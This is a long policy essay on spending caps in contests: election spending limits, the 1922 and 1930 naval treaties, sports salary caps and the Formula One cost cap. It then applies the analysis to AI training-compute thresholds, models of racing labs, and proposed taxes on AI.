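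In data from US states, Drazen and colleagues found that limiting contributions from PACs increased the number of PACs unless the limit was very strict. Most states' limits were loose enough to have this effect. Limiting each participant's spending also brought in more participants in Brazil. The US evidence supports the prediction about how many groups form, but more PACs could still give less money in total.

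### Spending outside the rules

Researchers can measure only the spending that candidates report. In Brazil, candidates must use a special bank account and report each transaction within 72 hours. Those who exceed the limit face a fine of five to ten times the excess, an eight-year ban from running for office and possible prosecution. These penalties discourage open violations but also give candidates a reason to hide spending. Avis and colleagues therefore include "informal" spending in their model, which covers anything from a candidate's own time on social media to vote buying.

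If candidates hide more spending when the limit is lower, the studies overstate how much a lower limit reduces spending. In Britain, 99.7 percent of candidates filed their returns and officials checked the receipts, but a candidate could still have left some spending out. Incumbents may have official resources that don't count toward the limit, such as free mail and paid trips to their constituencies. The same limit for both candidates could then leave the incumbent with more to spend.

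The amount of spending that moves outside a limit depends on the country's other rules. Brazil's limit covers what a party spends on a candidate's behalf, and the country has no PACs. Brazil also gives candidates free television and radio time, so they pay to produce advertisements but not to broadcast them. In the United States, a cap on candidates' own spending would not restrict spending by super PACs.

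Voters may learn something from a campaign, so the money is not necessarily all wasted. We can't tell from closer races and lower re-election rates whether voters got better representatives. Fouirnaies points out that higher limits could benefit voters if able candidates find it easier to raise money, but could harm poorer voters if wealthy politicians govern in their own interest.

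## Spending limits in sports leagues and naval treaties

Navies and Formula One teams have both faced limits on some inputs but not others. Campaign money that moves outside a spending limit can be hard to trace, but warships are easier to count and Formula One teams have to submit their accounts for inspection, so we can see where at least part of the spending went.

### Battleships and cruisers after 1922

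The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty in February 1922, partly to reduce "the burdens of competition in armament". The treaty text, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) each, Japan 315,000 tons, and France and Italy 175,000 tons each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. All five countries had to abandon their existing capital-ship building programs.

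The treaty was much looser on cruisers, which are smaller and faster. It limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but a country could build as many as it liked. According to the naval history site Naval Gazing (2018), Britain believed it needed 70 cruisers to police its empire, far more than the United States or Japan wanted. The dispute grew so heated that the negotiators gave up on limiting cruiser numbers or total tonnage. They also failed to agree on any limit for submarines.

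Over the next eight years, the British Empire laid down 15 cruisers with 8-inch guns, Japan 12 and the United States 10. The three powers laid down only two battleships in that time, both British and specifically allowed by the treaty. Pen & Sword's *Warships After London* describes a competition in submarines and in "treaty cruisers" built to the maximum size. France and Japan took particular advantage of this gap in the treaty to make up for their inferiority in capital ships.

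This is what the multi-input model predicts when a cap covers only one input. France and Japan also had more reason than the others to switch, because the treaty had given them lower battleship limits than Britain or the United States.

The limit on each cruiser's size worked more like a rigid cap. The United States planned to have 15 heavy cruisers by 1935 with a combined tonnage of 150,000, an average of 10,000 tons per ship, which was the most the treaty allowed. A navy that built a smaller cruiser risked meeting a rival's ship of the maximum size.

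### How much the treaty saved

*Washington Naval Treaty of 1922*, a set of slides from the wargame publisher Admiralty Trilogy, says the treaty required the five powers to scrap more than 1.6 million tons of capital ships. The next treaty allowed the three largest navies a combined 435,200 tons of heavy cruisers. Even if they had built all of that tonnage because of the battleship limits, it would have equaled only about a quarter of the tonnage scrapped.

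That comparison is rough. Many of the scrapped ships were old, so scrapping them saved running costs but not construction costs, and others were unfinished. A ton of cruiser did not cost the same as a ton of battleship, and the comparison leaves out light cruisers, submarines and the French and Italian fleets. On the other hand, Britain wanted 70 cruisers before the treaty, so it would probably have built some of them anyway.

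The savings on battleships were probably larger than the extra spending on cruisers. If so, the result differs from the all-pay model with equal costs, in which contestants move all the money they save into other inputs. This may be because the treaty also reduced what was at stake. The United States, Britain and Japan agreed not to build new fortifications or expand naval bases on many of their Pacific islands, which made it harder for each to threaten the others.

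In return for Japan's lower limit, the treaty required the Americans to shrink their own fleet. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* reports that Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led Japan's delegation, recognized this. A weaker contestant can gain from limits even if its own is stricter, as long as the stronger one gives up enough.

### Closing the gap in 1930

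The London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The table gives the totals from NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, along with the capital-ship limits from 1922.

| Maximum tonnage | United States | British Empire | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships (1922) | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 |
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 (18 ships) | 146,800 (15 ships) | 108,400 (12 ships) |
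| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 |

The treaty defined heavy cruisers as those with guns larger than 6.1 inches. For each of its last three heavy cruisers it gave up, the United States could have 15,166 tons of light ones. In effect, the negotiators had agreed to count one ton of heavy cruiser as about one and a half tons of light cruiser.

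The three powers also agreed to start no new battleships from 1931 to 1936 and to remove nine, totaling about 226,000 tons, from service. Each country could keep one of these ships, partly disarmed, for training.

The new limits did not reverse the cruiser buildup of the 1920s. Britain and Japan could keep as many heavy cruisers as they had already laid down, and the United States could build more. Eden Camp's *The London Naval Conference*, from a British museum, notes that some limits were higher than what the countries had at the time, and that the United States then built cruisers to fill its allowance. Building them also eased unemployment during the Depression, so the treaty may not have been the only motive.

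Japan may have gained from building early. It was allowed 60 percent of the American tonnage in capital ships and heavy cruisers, but 70 percent in light cruisers and destroyers and equal tonnage in submarines. The United States also agreed to delay its last three heavy cruisers, so Japan would have 12 to the American 15 until 1936. Contestants who expect a regulator to cap an input at existing levels have a reason to build up that input first.

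### How the naval limits ended

France and Italy did not accept the cruiser, destroyer and submarine limits. The other three countries therefore added an escalator clause, which let any of them exceed its limits if construction by an outside power threatened its security. The others could then make a proportionate increase. The clause let the three avoid falling behind a country that had no limits, but it also meant that construction by one outsider could loosen the limits for all of them.

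Germany was the most important outsider. In 1935 it began building submarines, which the Treaty of Versailles had forbidden. According to Naval Gazing (2019), Britain agreed to let Germany have a navy up to 35 percent as strong as Britain's, but Germany had laid down the battleship *Gneisenau* before the agreement was signed.

The London limits expired at the end of 1936. NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* lists only the United States, France and the British Empire as parties to the replacement treaty, which kept the limit of 35,000 tons per battleship and lowered the maximum gun size to 14 inches, provided the other Washington signatories also joined. According to the naval history site Navy General Board, six countries were designing or building new battleships by the mid-1930s, but only those three felt bound by the limits, and cheating had been a problem from the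 start.

### Salary caps and luxury taxes

Sports leagues often limit what teams spend on players. A hard salary cap is a fixed limit on payroll, at least formally. A luxury tax is a soft cap, which teams may exceed if they pay a charge on the excess. Kaplan and Wettstein cite American baseball and basketball as sports with luxury taxes.

In the all-pay model, a tight hard cap evens the odds between a richer and a poorer team but can raise total payroll, while a luxury tax lowers payroll and leaves the odds unchanged. A league that wants close competition should therefore prefer the hard cap, and one that only wants to restrain payroll should prefer the tax.

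Teams often find ways around hard caps. Besides the signing bonuses in American football, Kaplan and Wettstein mention an old wage limit in English football, which clubs evaded by paying players with cash in "brown paper envelopes". The effect of a cap is also hard to measure because leagues tend to change several rules at once. For example, the National Football League introduced its salary cap in 1994, just after it had given players more freedom to change teams.

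A cap that lowers payrolls does not necessarily save society any resources. Salaries are a transfer from owners to players, so the same athletes may play the same number of games for less money.

### The Formula One cost cap

Formula One, the top international motor racing championship, had no limit on team budgets until 2021. The motoring site NewsAuto puts spending by teams such as Mercedes, Ferrari and Red Bull at more than $400 million a season before the cap. The cap was $145 million in 2021, $140 million in 2022 and $135 million from 2023 to 2025, before adjustments for factors such as inflation (Barretto, 2026, *What is the F1 cost cap and why has it gone up?*).

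Comparing these figures would exaggerate the savings, because the cap covers only part of a team's budget. The current rules of the FIA, the sport's governing body, exclude marketing, drivers' pay and the pay of the three other highest-paid people in the team (*Financial Regulations (F1 Teams)*, 2026). A rich team can therefore still outspend its rivals on a star driver or a leading engineer, and the FIA's findings that teams complied with the cap don't show whether their total spending fell.

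The FIA has had to prevent teams from shifting spending into categories exempt from the cap. Teams may exclude staff bonuses from capped costs, but only up to 20 percent of fixed pay or a set maximum, whichever is lower. Autosport (2025) explains that this limit stops teams from cutting wages and paying bonuses instead, and reports that the FIA also blocked Red Bull from moving assets into an exempt department.

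In 2026 the cap rose to $215 million, but Barretto describes the change as roughly neutral because the cap now covers more spending. For example, teams must count the annual depreciation of their equipment and the full cost of staff who spend any time on Formula One.

### Breaches and penalties

Under the FIA's *Formula 1 Financial Regulations* (2024), a team that exceeds the cap by less than 5 percent may face a fine, a sporting penalty or both. A team that exceeds it by 5 percent or more must lose points in the teams' championship. The cap is therefore soft for small breaches but closer to rigid at 5 percent, where the penalty jumps.

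The table shows breaches with known penalties, from Autosport's *Full FIA report on Red Bull F1 cost cap breach and penalty* and Formula 1's *How the FIA Cost Cap story unfolded* and *FIA confirm Williams’ minor 2025 Cost Cap overspend breach*.

| Accounts for | Team and breach | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Red Bull: £1.864 million (1.6%) over the cap, and inaccurate accounts | $7 million fine; 10% less aerodynamic testing for a year |
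| 2021 | Williams: missed the filing deadline | $25,000 fine |
| 2025 | Williams: £627,000 (0.48%) over the cap, and a procedural breach | Fine; 1.5% less aerodynamic testing for a year |
| 2025 | Alpine: wrongly excluded some costs but stayed under the cap | Fine |

Both overspends came from disputes about which costs counted. Red Bull had reported spending £3.7 million less than the cap, but the FIA found £5.6 million in costs that the team had wrongly excluded or adjusted, including catering, sick pay and engine use. The FIA accepted that Red Bull would have been only 0.37 percent over the cap if it had treated a tax credit correctly.

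Red Bull's fine was roughly three times its overspend. But fines do not count toward the cap, so a team with a rich owner can pay one without spending less on its car. Red Bull also lost testing time, which is harder to make up for with money. This penalty works as a tighter cap on another input, so it also helps the team's rivals.

Motor Sport Magazine's *What is Formula 1's cost cap?* reports that every team complied in 2022 and 2023. Every team also stayed under the cap in 2024, although Autosport notes that Aston Martin made a procedural error. This record suggests that penalties can keep reported spending close to a limit when a regulator can inspect the accounts and every contestant wants to stay in the championship.

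### Did the cost cap make racing closer?

In their master's thesis, *The Impact of Financial Regulations on Competitive Balance*, Foghsgaard and Nymand compared races from 1998 to 2023 and found that the financial rules had an ambiguous effect.

*Ranking-based competitive balance measures in Formula One* (Petróczy and Csató, 2026) covers all 1,125 races from 1950 to 2024. One of its measures is the share of pairs of drivers who finish a race in the opposite order from how they started. A higher share means a less predictable race. If four drivers start in the order A, B, C, D and finish in the order C, A, D, B, three of the six pairs have switched, for a score of 0.5.

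On this measure, races in the last two decades were less competitive than ever before. Petróczy and Csató also found lasting changes in the trend around 1965, 1981 and 1992, but not around 2021. Their main test could not have detected one that late, because it required at least 11 seasons on each side. They also found no change around 2021 when they allowed periods as short as four seasons, but four seasons under a cap are too few to rule out a modest effect.

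Other measures did improve. Prince, in *The Impact of FIA's 2022 Rule Changes on Competitive Balance*, estimates that the standard deviation of lap times fell by 8.8 percent between 2021 and 2022. But Prince attributes the improvement to new car design rules that took effect in 2022. The cap applied in both seasons, so the comparison can't isolate its effect.

Mastromarco and Runkel found that Formula One's rule changes usually follow unbalanced seasons and improve competitive balance afterward, according to Petróczy and Csató's summary of their study. Some of that improvement might have happened without the rule changes, as an unusually dominant team lost its lead.

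A cap can also protect a leader. *F1's cost cap makes fightbacks more "painful", says FIA* reports the governing body's view that the cap may have brought teams closer together but makes it harder for struggling teams to recover. A team that starts with a slow car can't simply spend more to catch up. This resembles the election model in which a strict limit preserves an incumbent's initial advantage. For 2026, the sport gave extra development allowances to engine manufacturers that had fallen behind.

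### Few contestants and no comparison group

The limits applied to all five powers that signed the Washington treaty and to all of the roughly ten Formula One teams, which leaves no similar group without limits for comparison. Other events could also explain lower spending. Governments had less money during the Depression, and the pandemic left some racing teams desperately short of money. The planned Formula One cost cap was $175 million before the pandemic and $145 million after it began.

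We also can't tell from these cases whether a cap raises total spending in the way Che and Gale predicted. We would need figures for everything the contestants spent, including on inputs the cap didn't cover, and some idea of what they would have spent without the cap.

Sports leagues have advantages in limiting spending that rival states and firms usually lack. Teams sell broadcasting rights together and share the income, so each benefits when its rivals survive. A league also decides who may compete. The FIA can exclude a team from the championship for a serious breach, whereas excluding Germany from a naval treaty could not stop it from building battleships.

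## Training-compute limits as effort caps

The EU and California use training compute, the number of computing operations used to train a model, to decide which AI developers have extra duties. Neither limits how much compute a developer may use. Contest theory suggests that a hard cap on training compute would probably not raise total spending much among the leading labs. A bigger problem is that labs could replace some training compute with better algorithms, more computing power when the model is used, or learning from rivals' models.

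### Thresholds, ceilings and waiting periods

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶.

A threshold of this kind makes higher effort more costly without forbidding it. Suppose that in the all-pay auction with valuations of 180 and 60, any effort above 25 triggers duties that cost 1. A few bids that would have been just above 25 drop to exactly 25, but expected outlays (effort plus duties) and the odds of winning stay the same. Total effort falls only from 40 to about 39.2.

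Hard ceilings on training compute exist only in proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, contains a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and restrict some AI research. The treaty is meant to halt dangerous advances while preserving access to current, safe applications.

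Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wants to limit speed instead. In September, his *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for labs to improve their models more slowly. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the labs, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

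The speed limit would require labs to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic will wait 14 days. It also postponed the initial training of its next model from November to at least January.

During the wait, a lab can continue its research with its previous model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are this short because the previous model is only slightly behind. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, also considers 14 days far too short.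 He supposes six further generations of models, over which the waits would total only 84 days.

The US government has chosen a voluntary approach, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) signed on September 29, 2026. According to Gan, each company agrees to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor and set up an independent board committee. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed.

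### Could a ceiling increase spending?

A cap can't raise total spending if it is below what contestants already spend on average, unless it draws in new contestants. For example, two contestants who may each spend at most 15 can't spend more than 30 in total. In the running example, contestants spend 20 on average without a cap, and the harmful range of caps also begins at 20. A regulator can apply this test without knowing anyone's valuation.

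A ceiling of 10²⁴ operations is well below what the leading labs use for their largest models, so it would limit the size of any single training run. But a lab could train more models, each within the limit. The Washington Naval Treaty left a similar gap by limiting the size of cruisers but not their number.

A looser ceiling could raise total spending, but only slightly if the leading labs value winning almost equally. A cap can't raise total spending when their valuations are equal, and can raise it by at most 9 percent when they are 72 and 60.

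Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have repeatedly overtaken one another on capability tests, which suggests that they are closely matched. But these tests measure what a lab has achieved so far, not how much it values winning. A company that sells only AI may have more at stake than one with other large businesses, and a company that makes its own chips may pay less for each unit of effort.

Contestants who perform equally can have very different valuations. In the all-pay auction, the contestant with a valuation of 60 stays out two times in three, but when it competes, its bids have the same distribution as those of the contestant with a valuation of 180. A regulator who looked only at the bids of active contestants could not tell the two apart. In a lottery contest, however, effort is proportional to valuation, so equal efforts at equal cost do imply equal valuations.

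The perverse effect also requires that a slightly better model wins nearly everything. This seems unlikely while customers can switch between models and several labs can earn revenue at once. It would be more plausible if labs believed that the first lab to automate AI research would gain a lead nobody could close.

### Why racing labs refuse to wait

A ceiling could reduce risk as well as spending, by giving safety research time to catch up. Gan's model of three racing labs shows why they might not slow down on their own. The more of its computing power a lab spends on capability research, the earlier it reaches the end of the takeoff period, when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. If lab n gets there at date Tₙ, its chance of winning the commercial prize is

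pₙ = e^(−κTₙ) / (e^(−κT₁) + e^(−κT₂) + e^(−κT₃)).

The parameter κ measures how much arriving early matters. Gan sets it at 0.075 per month, so a lab that arrives a year ahead of two tied rivals wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third if all three arrive together. The prize is half of the industry's total value, and the labs share the other half equally, unless a catastrophe wipes out both halves.

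Delay helps because safety research continues, so labs know more about safety when they reach each level of capability. Gan measures this benefit by how much one more month of delay reduces cumulative hazard. Cumulative hazard is the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period. For example, a hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to 12 percent in a year, which means about an 11 percent chance of catastrophe.

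A lab accepts another month of delay only if the reduction is large enough to clear a hurdle:

1. Arriving a month later costs a lab 0.25 percent of its expected payoff, because it discounts future income.
2. If its rivals don't slow down too, the lab also loses 2.5 percent through worse odds of winning the prize, so the total cost is 2.75 percent.
3. A lab that slows down alone removes only a third of the hazard that all three would remove together. The reduction from a joint delay would therefore have to be three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent, to make delay worthwhile for one lab.

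Under a common rule, everyone slows down together and the odds of winning don't change. The hurdle is then only 0.25 percent.

| | Share of compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Same, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
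| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The common rule starts as a near-total ban but loosens over time because it limits a share of computing power, not an amount. Gan assumes that each lab's computing power doubles every six months. After 69 months, it has grown almost 2,900-fold, so 0.06 percent of the new total is about 1.7 times everything the lab had at the start. A racing lab finishes the period using four times its initial computing power for research. Most of the slowdown therefore comes early. A fixed cap on the number of operations would not loosen this way.

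The 75 percent, like the 18 months, is an assumption from the AI Futures Project's scenario, not an estimate of the real risk. Gan chose κ to make racing labs use half their computing power for research, so the model can't test whether labs race that hard. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the racing hurdle falls to 1.7 percent a month and a common rule reduces the chance of catastrophe to 3.8 percent.

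The case for delay depends most on whether time makes AI safer. Half of the hazard at full speed comes from the existence of a dangerous model, and that part accumulates for as long as the model exists. If safety knowledge did not grow, slower development would only prolong the danger, and even labs choosing a common rule would not choose to slow down.

### One lab's restraint and compulsory safety work

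Gan also calculates what happens when one lab limits its capability research and the other two respond.

| Limit on capability research | Rivals' research share if only one lab adopts it | Chance of catastrophe if only one lab adopts it | Chance of catastrophe if all three adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of compute | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

If one lab restrains itself alone, it achieves 27 to 30 percent of the risk reduction that would come from holding all labs to the same limit. The restrained lab's research becomes less dangerous, and its rivals also slow down somewhat. But if the prize were a smaller part of what the labs have at stake, a little restraint by one lab would make the others speed up.

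Anthropic's 14-day wait is far milder than any of these limits, so Gan's model gives little reason to expect a large direct effect. Amodei hopes other companies will copy responsible practices to attract staff and customers, but the model doesn't include that kind of imitation.

The White House accord could reduce risk by leading labs to do more safety work, but labs might respond by racing harder. In the baseline, each lab spends 5 percent of its computing power on safety. If a regulator raised that share to 25 percent, racing labs would put the rest into capability research, leaving nothing for customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 percent. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to about 4 percent.

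More productive safety research has a similar effect. If each month of it produced 25 percent more knowledge and labs kept their original speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 63 percent. But labs would raise their research share from 50 to 61 percent, so the chance would fall only to 66 percent. Part of this result comes from Gan's assumption that labs ignore both revenue from customers during the takeoff and harm to anyone else, which gives them less reason to hold back than real companies might have.

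### When labs can hold each other back

In Gan's model, labs choose a research share once and never react to one another. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed at any time, so each can respond to the other's racing by racing too. The firms' top speed is 1, and safety advances at a slower speed, g. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability rises.

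Compared with keeping pace with safety, racing adds 1 − g of capability per unit of time. It therefore makes a firm's profit grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) if both firms race, and by (1 − g)α if only one does. The outcome depends on how the danger of racing, which Fudenberg and Koh summarize as a constant hazard rate, compares with these two gains:

- Below the smaller gain, the firms can't sustain restraint.
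- Between the two, both racing and restraint can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other.
- Above the larger gain, restraint can last, but a race in which both firms always go at top speed can't.

With α = 2, β = 1 and safety advancing at half the firms' top speed, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2 if safety advances at nine tenths of that speed. Faster safety research therefore makes restraint easier to sustain, because a firm gives up less by waiting for safety to catch up. In Gan's model, better safety research instead makes labs go faster, partly because they can't reward one another for slowing down.

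In the middle range, both firms would rather hold back together, but neither gains by slowing down if the other always races. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that waits for its rival to catch up and then resumes racing earns about 1.5 percent less than one that never slows down. A common rule could help here by changing what each firm expects the other to do, even without rewards or punishments.

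Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide what they have built. If rivals see a new model only after a lag of L, a firm that cheats can build a lead of L(1 − g) before anyone responds. The unit of time here is how long a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability. When the danger is in the middle range and never exceeds the upper cutoff, restraint lasts only if the lag is short enough. Firms need to detect cheating sooner when they face a lower risk of disaster: with the first set of numbers above, a constant hazard above the safety line and a discount rate of 3, the formula gives a longest workable lag of 0.61 at a hazard of 0.9, but only 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6.

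Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators inside the labs could shorten this lag. Anthropic agreed in October to an independent assessment by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Delaying a model's public release could lengthen the lag if the lab keeps developing the model internally and nobody outside can see its progress.

Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, treats stopping as permanent. If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, neither goes past the point where, even with its rival standing still, the extra profit from a further advance would no longer justify the danger. Competition can raise this limit considerably. In one example, the limit is a technology level of about 1.0 if market shares don't depend on technology, and about 3.5 if they depend on it moderately.

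If a firm learns too slowly that its rival has stopped, endless racing becomes an equilibrium in which disaster is certain. A firm that stopped first would fall behind while its rival, unaware, kept increasing the danger. When firms learn of a stop quickly enough, they always stop eventually, but they may still go too far because each would like the other to stop first.

If each firm also thinks the other will probably never stop, both race until disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can initially make matters worse, because each firm loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped. A small increase in monitoring speed may therefore fail even if a large one would succeed.

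### What can replace training compute

A ceiling on training compute limits only one of the inputs that make a model capable. If labs could substitute other inputs, it would act as a soft cap on capability, as in the earlier example with money and labor. It would lower capability but might not reduce total spending.

Better algorithms are one substitute for compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given performance level halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a lab under a fixed ceiling could match performance that once took ten times as much compute after about 27 months. A regulator would have to cut the ceiling by 90% over the same period to hold capability constant.

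But a ceiling might slow progress. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency from 2012 to 2023. Their experiments on small models and a survey of other research explained less than a 100-fold gain. Most of the rest came from improvements that help large models more than small ones, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A strict ceiling would keep labs at scales where such improvements help less.

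Researchers also disagree about whether labs can replace compute with people. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on four leading labs from 2014 to 2024. In one version of their analysis, researchers and research compute are good substitutes, which implies that labs could partly get around a compute cap by hiring more researchers. In another, which accounts for the growing size of experiments on frontier models, each is of little use without the other, which implies that a cap would limit effort fairly well.

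AI systems can now do some of this research. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times. A ceiling on training would not limit the computing power that labs use to run such systems, and could free up more chips to run them. Amodei's waiting period addresses this substitute more directly, but only for the newest model.

Labs can also train on the output of rivals' models and have their own models reason for longer. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) trained an existing open model on only 1,000 questions, with worked reasoning generated by a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. The resulting model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics by up to 27 percent. Making it reason for longer raised its score on one mathematics test from 50 to 57 percent.

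The extra training was tiny, but it built on a model that had taken about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, more than Scher and colleagues would allow. Their ceiling would stop labs from training another such model from scratch but would do much less to stop them from improving existing models, which may be why the draft also restricts research.

Learning from rivals can weaken labs' incentive to race as well as the compute limit. In Gan's model, if every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. In practice, labs publish late and leave out private research, and what they publish also helps foreign competitors. Even so, a lab that expects others to copy its work quickly may have less reason to race.

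Any ceiling would also give labs a reason to cheat, for example by underreporting their compute or moving work to places the rule doesn't reach. At the pace set by Gan's common rule, a secret head start of one month would raise a lab's expected payoff by about 2.75 percent, while the added risk would take away less than 0.1 percent. Inspectors could look for large data centers, which need many chips and a lot of electricity. Better algorithms leave no comparable physical trace, so a ban on research would be harder to enforce than a ceiling on compute.

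## Levies on AI investment and subsidies for safety

US lawmakers have proposed many taxes on AI, nearly all to raise money rather than to slow a race. Formal models suggest that raising the price of all compute could make AI less safe, because labs would also buy less compute for safety research. A levy on capability research alone that funds safety work avoids this problem, but only if inspectors can tell the two kinds of research apart.

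### What lawmakers want to tax

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options at every stage of the AI business. For chips, these include a tax on computer equipment and a tariff or export fee on AI chips.

Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act would put a price on computing. Leahey (2026) calls some of the bill's choices odd and quotes a commentary noting that its unit of processing is 10 kilobytes of data. That unit is a poor measure of compute because a computer can perform a few operations or a great many on the same 10 kilobytes.

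A bill from Representatives Greg Casar, Sara Jacobs and Valerie Foushee would tax the use of AI models. Major AI companies would pay 2 percent of the value of their tokens (the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) or 3 percent of their AI revenue, whichever is more. The rates would rise if unemployment went above 5 percent, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

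Virginia lawmakers approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centers' electricity use, according to Faivre and Cen's *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In Congress, Senator Ron Wyden wants a low single-digit percentage tax on data centers' gross receipts. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) sets out the plan, which would also cover data centers in space.

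Other governments want to tax AI but struggle to define what they would tax. The economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin asked, "What counts as one robot?" in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026).

### Raising money or slowing the race

Gordon and Patel complain in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that lawmakers are arguing about which tax to adopt before deciding what it is for. In a contest, the choice of tax depends heavily on its purpose.

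In the all-pay auction with valuations of 180 and 60, a 3 percent tax on the prize lowers both valuations by 3 percent, so total effort falls from 40 to 38.8. The tax raises 4.8, because the prize is worth 160 on average to its winner. Raising the same 4.8 from a tax on effort would require a rate of about 14 percent and would cut effort to 35.2, a reduction four times as large. A government should therefore tax AI revenue if it wants to raise money without slowing the race much, and tax labs' spending on the race if it wants to slow it.

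Most proposals belong in the first group. Wyden's staff write that theirs "will not end data center development". *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes taxing only tokens sold for final use, so as not to distort AI development. It rates a tax on computing operations as a greater risk to innovation, but that tax would appeal to someone trying to slow a race for the same reason. Brookings' *Future tax policy* likewise separates final AI services from productive investment.

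Support for using a tax to slow AI down is harder to find. The newsletter *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* responds to the economist Simon Johnson, who considers a compute tax sensible. It agrees that the tax would slow automation but argues that the lost output makes it about as bad as a tax can be. The argument concerns automation in general, not rival labs. Faivre and Cen count catastrophic risk among the costs that AI companies impose on others, but note that nobody can measure it well enough to set a tax rate.

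Wyden's plan would still partly tax effort. A company that trains models in its own data centers has no receipts for doing so, so the plan would treat the largest operators as having receipts of at least their costs plus a profit margin. With a 3 percent rate and a 10 percent margin, for example, this would work like a 3.3 percent tax on the cost of running the data center. But the tax would apply equally to capability research, safety research and serving customers.

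### Tax breaks and the size of the base

Existing tax breaks encourage the spending that a levy would discourage. Many states exempt data centers from sales tax or reduce their property tax, although Ohio and Utah have moved to limit such incentives. AI Now Institute's *Repeal or Roll Back Federal Tax Incentives and Subsidies* notes that a federal law of July 2025 allows 100 percent bonus depreciation on data-center equipment. This lets a company deduct the full cost in the first year.

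This break is worth less than the full tax saving, because the company would otherwise deduct the same amount later. At the 21 percent corporate tax rate, deducting $100 of equipment immediately saves $21 in tax. Spreading the deduction over five years would save an amount worth about $18 today at 8 percent interest, so the subsidy is about $3.

Senator Mark Warner's bill would end the tax break for AI data centers that don't meet a high environmental standard. Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson, in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, estimate that the bill would raise $29.9 billion over ten years, but would slightly reduce revenue each year from 2034 because companies would by then be claiming the postponed deductions.

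An immediate deduction also helps only companies with profits to deduct it from. Ramzanali writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and pay no federal corporate income tax. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, not all of it related to AI. The tax code may therefore favor labs inside large, profitable companies, unless data-center owners pass their savings on to the labs that rent from them.

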